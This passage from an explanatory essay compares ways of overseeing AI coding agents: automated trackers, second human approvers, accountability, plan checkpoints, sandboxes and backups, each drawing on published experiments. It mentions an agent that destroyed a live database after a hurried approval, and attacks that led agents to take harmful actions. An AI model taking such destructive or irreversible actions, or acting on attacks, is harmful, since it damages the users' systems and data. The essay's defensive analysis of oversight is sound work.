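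It also makes the approver's responsibility clearer than any other design that relies on her click. If she reads what an action will do, next to her own words forbidding it, and allows it anyway, she can hardly say she didn't know. This works only if the statement is right. When Hossain and colleagues tested the tracking program without people, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as undetermined. If the ledger wrongly suggests that an action is harmless, whoever built it bears much of the responsibility for the resulting approval. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice false statements.

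The tracking program did even better when it could block actions itself. One agent carried out harmful actions in 52 of 120 attacks without the program and in 6 with it. The agent still finished 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program block what it can identify and sending people only the cases it can't classify, with the missing evidence marked.

### A second human approver

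Hospitals and airports often have two people check the same thing. Whether this helps depends on how much each person relaxes because of the other. Cymek (2024) measured this in two experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 images that resembled mammograms for a hidden letter E, which only one image in ten contained. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

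In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, which is called blinded inspection. Team members spent as long on each image as people working alone, and a pair together found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for one person. Two people who each find 40% independently should find about 64% between them (1 − 0.6²), so the pairs lost nothing by working as a team.

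In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a partner. The marks were scripted, and were perfect until the last quarter, when they stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, whose partners would supposedly see their marks. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from either. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for people working alone.

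A second person helped considerably in both arrangements, even though seeing a partner's marks seems to have made people a little less thorough. That risk is greater for people who are busy with something else. In the chemical experiment mentioned earlier, participants who were doing two other jobs checked less carefully when the first checker was almost faultless. Approvers are usually busy too, since they answer prompts in the middle of their own work.

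A company that wants two approvers should therefore hide the first one's answer from the second and let either refuse. If each approver independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, two would still catch only about 25%, for twice the labour. Two careful people who each caught 60% would catch 84%, so the arrangement makes sense for rare, important actions that both will study closely.

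Adding a second approver does not clarify who is responsible, and may make it less clear, because each approver can say she trusted the other to look. The company can reduce this problem by making each approver answerable for a different check. For example, one could check that the command matches its description, and the other that it affects nothing beyond the task.

### Having to justify a decision

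Cymek suggests that stressing people's individual accountability might counteract a loss of effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested a version of this idea in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People using such an aid can miss a problem because the aid didn't mention it, or follow its advice when other instruments contradict it.

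Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these mistakes. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, didn't have the same benefit. This difference may help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, since they probably assumed they would be judged on their coding and not on their answers to the prompts.

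An approver is often in the same situation. Her manager notices whether the migration is finished by five o'clock and asks about the prompts only if something goes wrong. A log with her name in it makes her accountable only in theory. A company could make that accountability real by picking a few approvals each week and asking the approvers what they had checked, without penalizing anyone for having delayed the work.

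This is the only design in which clearer responsibility is meant to prevent the harm, but it can't supply missing information. If the engineer had expected to explain her decision, she might have spent five minutes on the preview, which would have shown her the live database. If there had been no preview, expecting to explain the decision would only have made an approver more anxious. The company would have had someone to blame but would have been no safer.

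### Plans and checkpoints

People push back on plans much more often than on single actions, so one alternative is to have them approve the plan but not each step. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can accept it and either leave the later steps to the automated reviewer or approve each edit herself. She can also send the plan back with changes or rewrite it in a text editor.

We don't know how many harmful plans people catch, because nobody seems to have planted dangerous plans in people's work the way Anthropic did with commands. Plan approval should be good at catching a bad approach but poor at catching a bad detail. The engineer might have stopped to think if her plan had read "replace the current state file with the archived one, then destroy everything listed in it" instead of just "remove the duplicates".

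Accepting a plan makes a person answerable for the approach and for any consequences that someone in her position should have expected. It is a weaker basis for holding her responsible for a step the agent came up with an hour later. Combining plan approval with automated review divides the work sensibly, since the person decides what the agent should do and the reviewer checks that it does no more than that. But if the plan is vaguely worded, the reviewer may conclude that she consented to almost any later step.

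Checkpoints are a compromise between one decision at the start and a decision at every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to check as a problem of saving time. Each check takes some of the user's attention, but an unnoticed mistake spoils the steps that follow. Suppose an agent takes 20 one-minute steps and goes wrong at step 4. A user who checks only at the end loses 17 minutes of work. A user who checks after every fifth step loses two minutes of work and spends another two on four half-minute checks. In their experiment, people finished sooner with checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and most preferred them.

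That reasoning holds only if the agent can redo the spoiled work. It can't restore a deleted database or recall an email sent to the wrong person, so the schedule that saves the most time may put a check just after a step that can't be undone. To prevent serious harm, the agent has to stop before every such step, even if the last check was very recent. The approver then gets fewer prompts than if she approved every action, and has a better idea of how the task is going when she decides, so it is fairer to expect her to know what she is agreeing to.

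### Sandboxes and reversible actions

The remaining designs don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A permission determines whether the agent may run a command, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it runs. An agent confined to one folder can ruin the files there, but it can't delete the user's photographs stored elsewhere, whatever she approves inside the sandbox.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the internet or the rest of the machine weakens the isolation. In the database example, the engineer's agent needed access to the company's cloud account, which also contained the live site. Narrower access would have helped, such as credentials that could change the new setup but not the old one.

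If the reviewer keeps receiving routine requests, OpenAI recommends that users first widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding one folder, so they don't end up writing a rule that allows every Python command.

Making actions reversible is another way to limit the damage. Yan suggests that for an action the user can undo, the agent could show a short countdown and then proceed. The user would have to act only if she objected, by cancelling the action during the countdown or reversing it later. Anthropic's decision to let the agent edit project files without review rests on the same idea. But somebody has to notice the mistake while it can still be reversed, and a file that the agent quietly emptied may not be missed for months.

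With a recent backup that the agent couldn't change or delete, the engineer would have lost only an afternoon restoring the site, even if every reviewer, human or automated, had misjudged the command.

With these designs, responsibility also falls fairly clearly on whoever drew the boundary, issued the credentials or decided where to keep the backups. They usually made that decision well in advance, with time to think. In a company, the responsible party is normally the employer or the team that runs its systems. An engineer working alone is responsible herself, but at least for a decision she had the information to make.

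Nobody can take back information once it has left the company, and a backup can't undo a leaked password or a message that a customer has already read. Anthropic's reviewer blocks the agent from sending secrets or private code to outside destinations, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which makes it clear who decided. Some users also choose to approve ordinary messages themselves. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. A Nuro engineer who relies on auto mode for all his coding goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's work.
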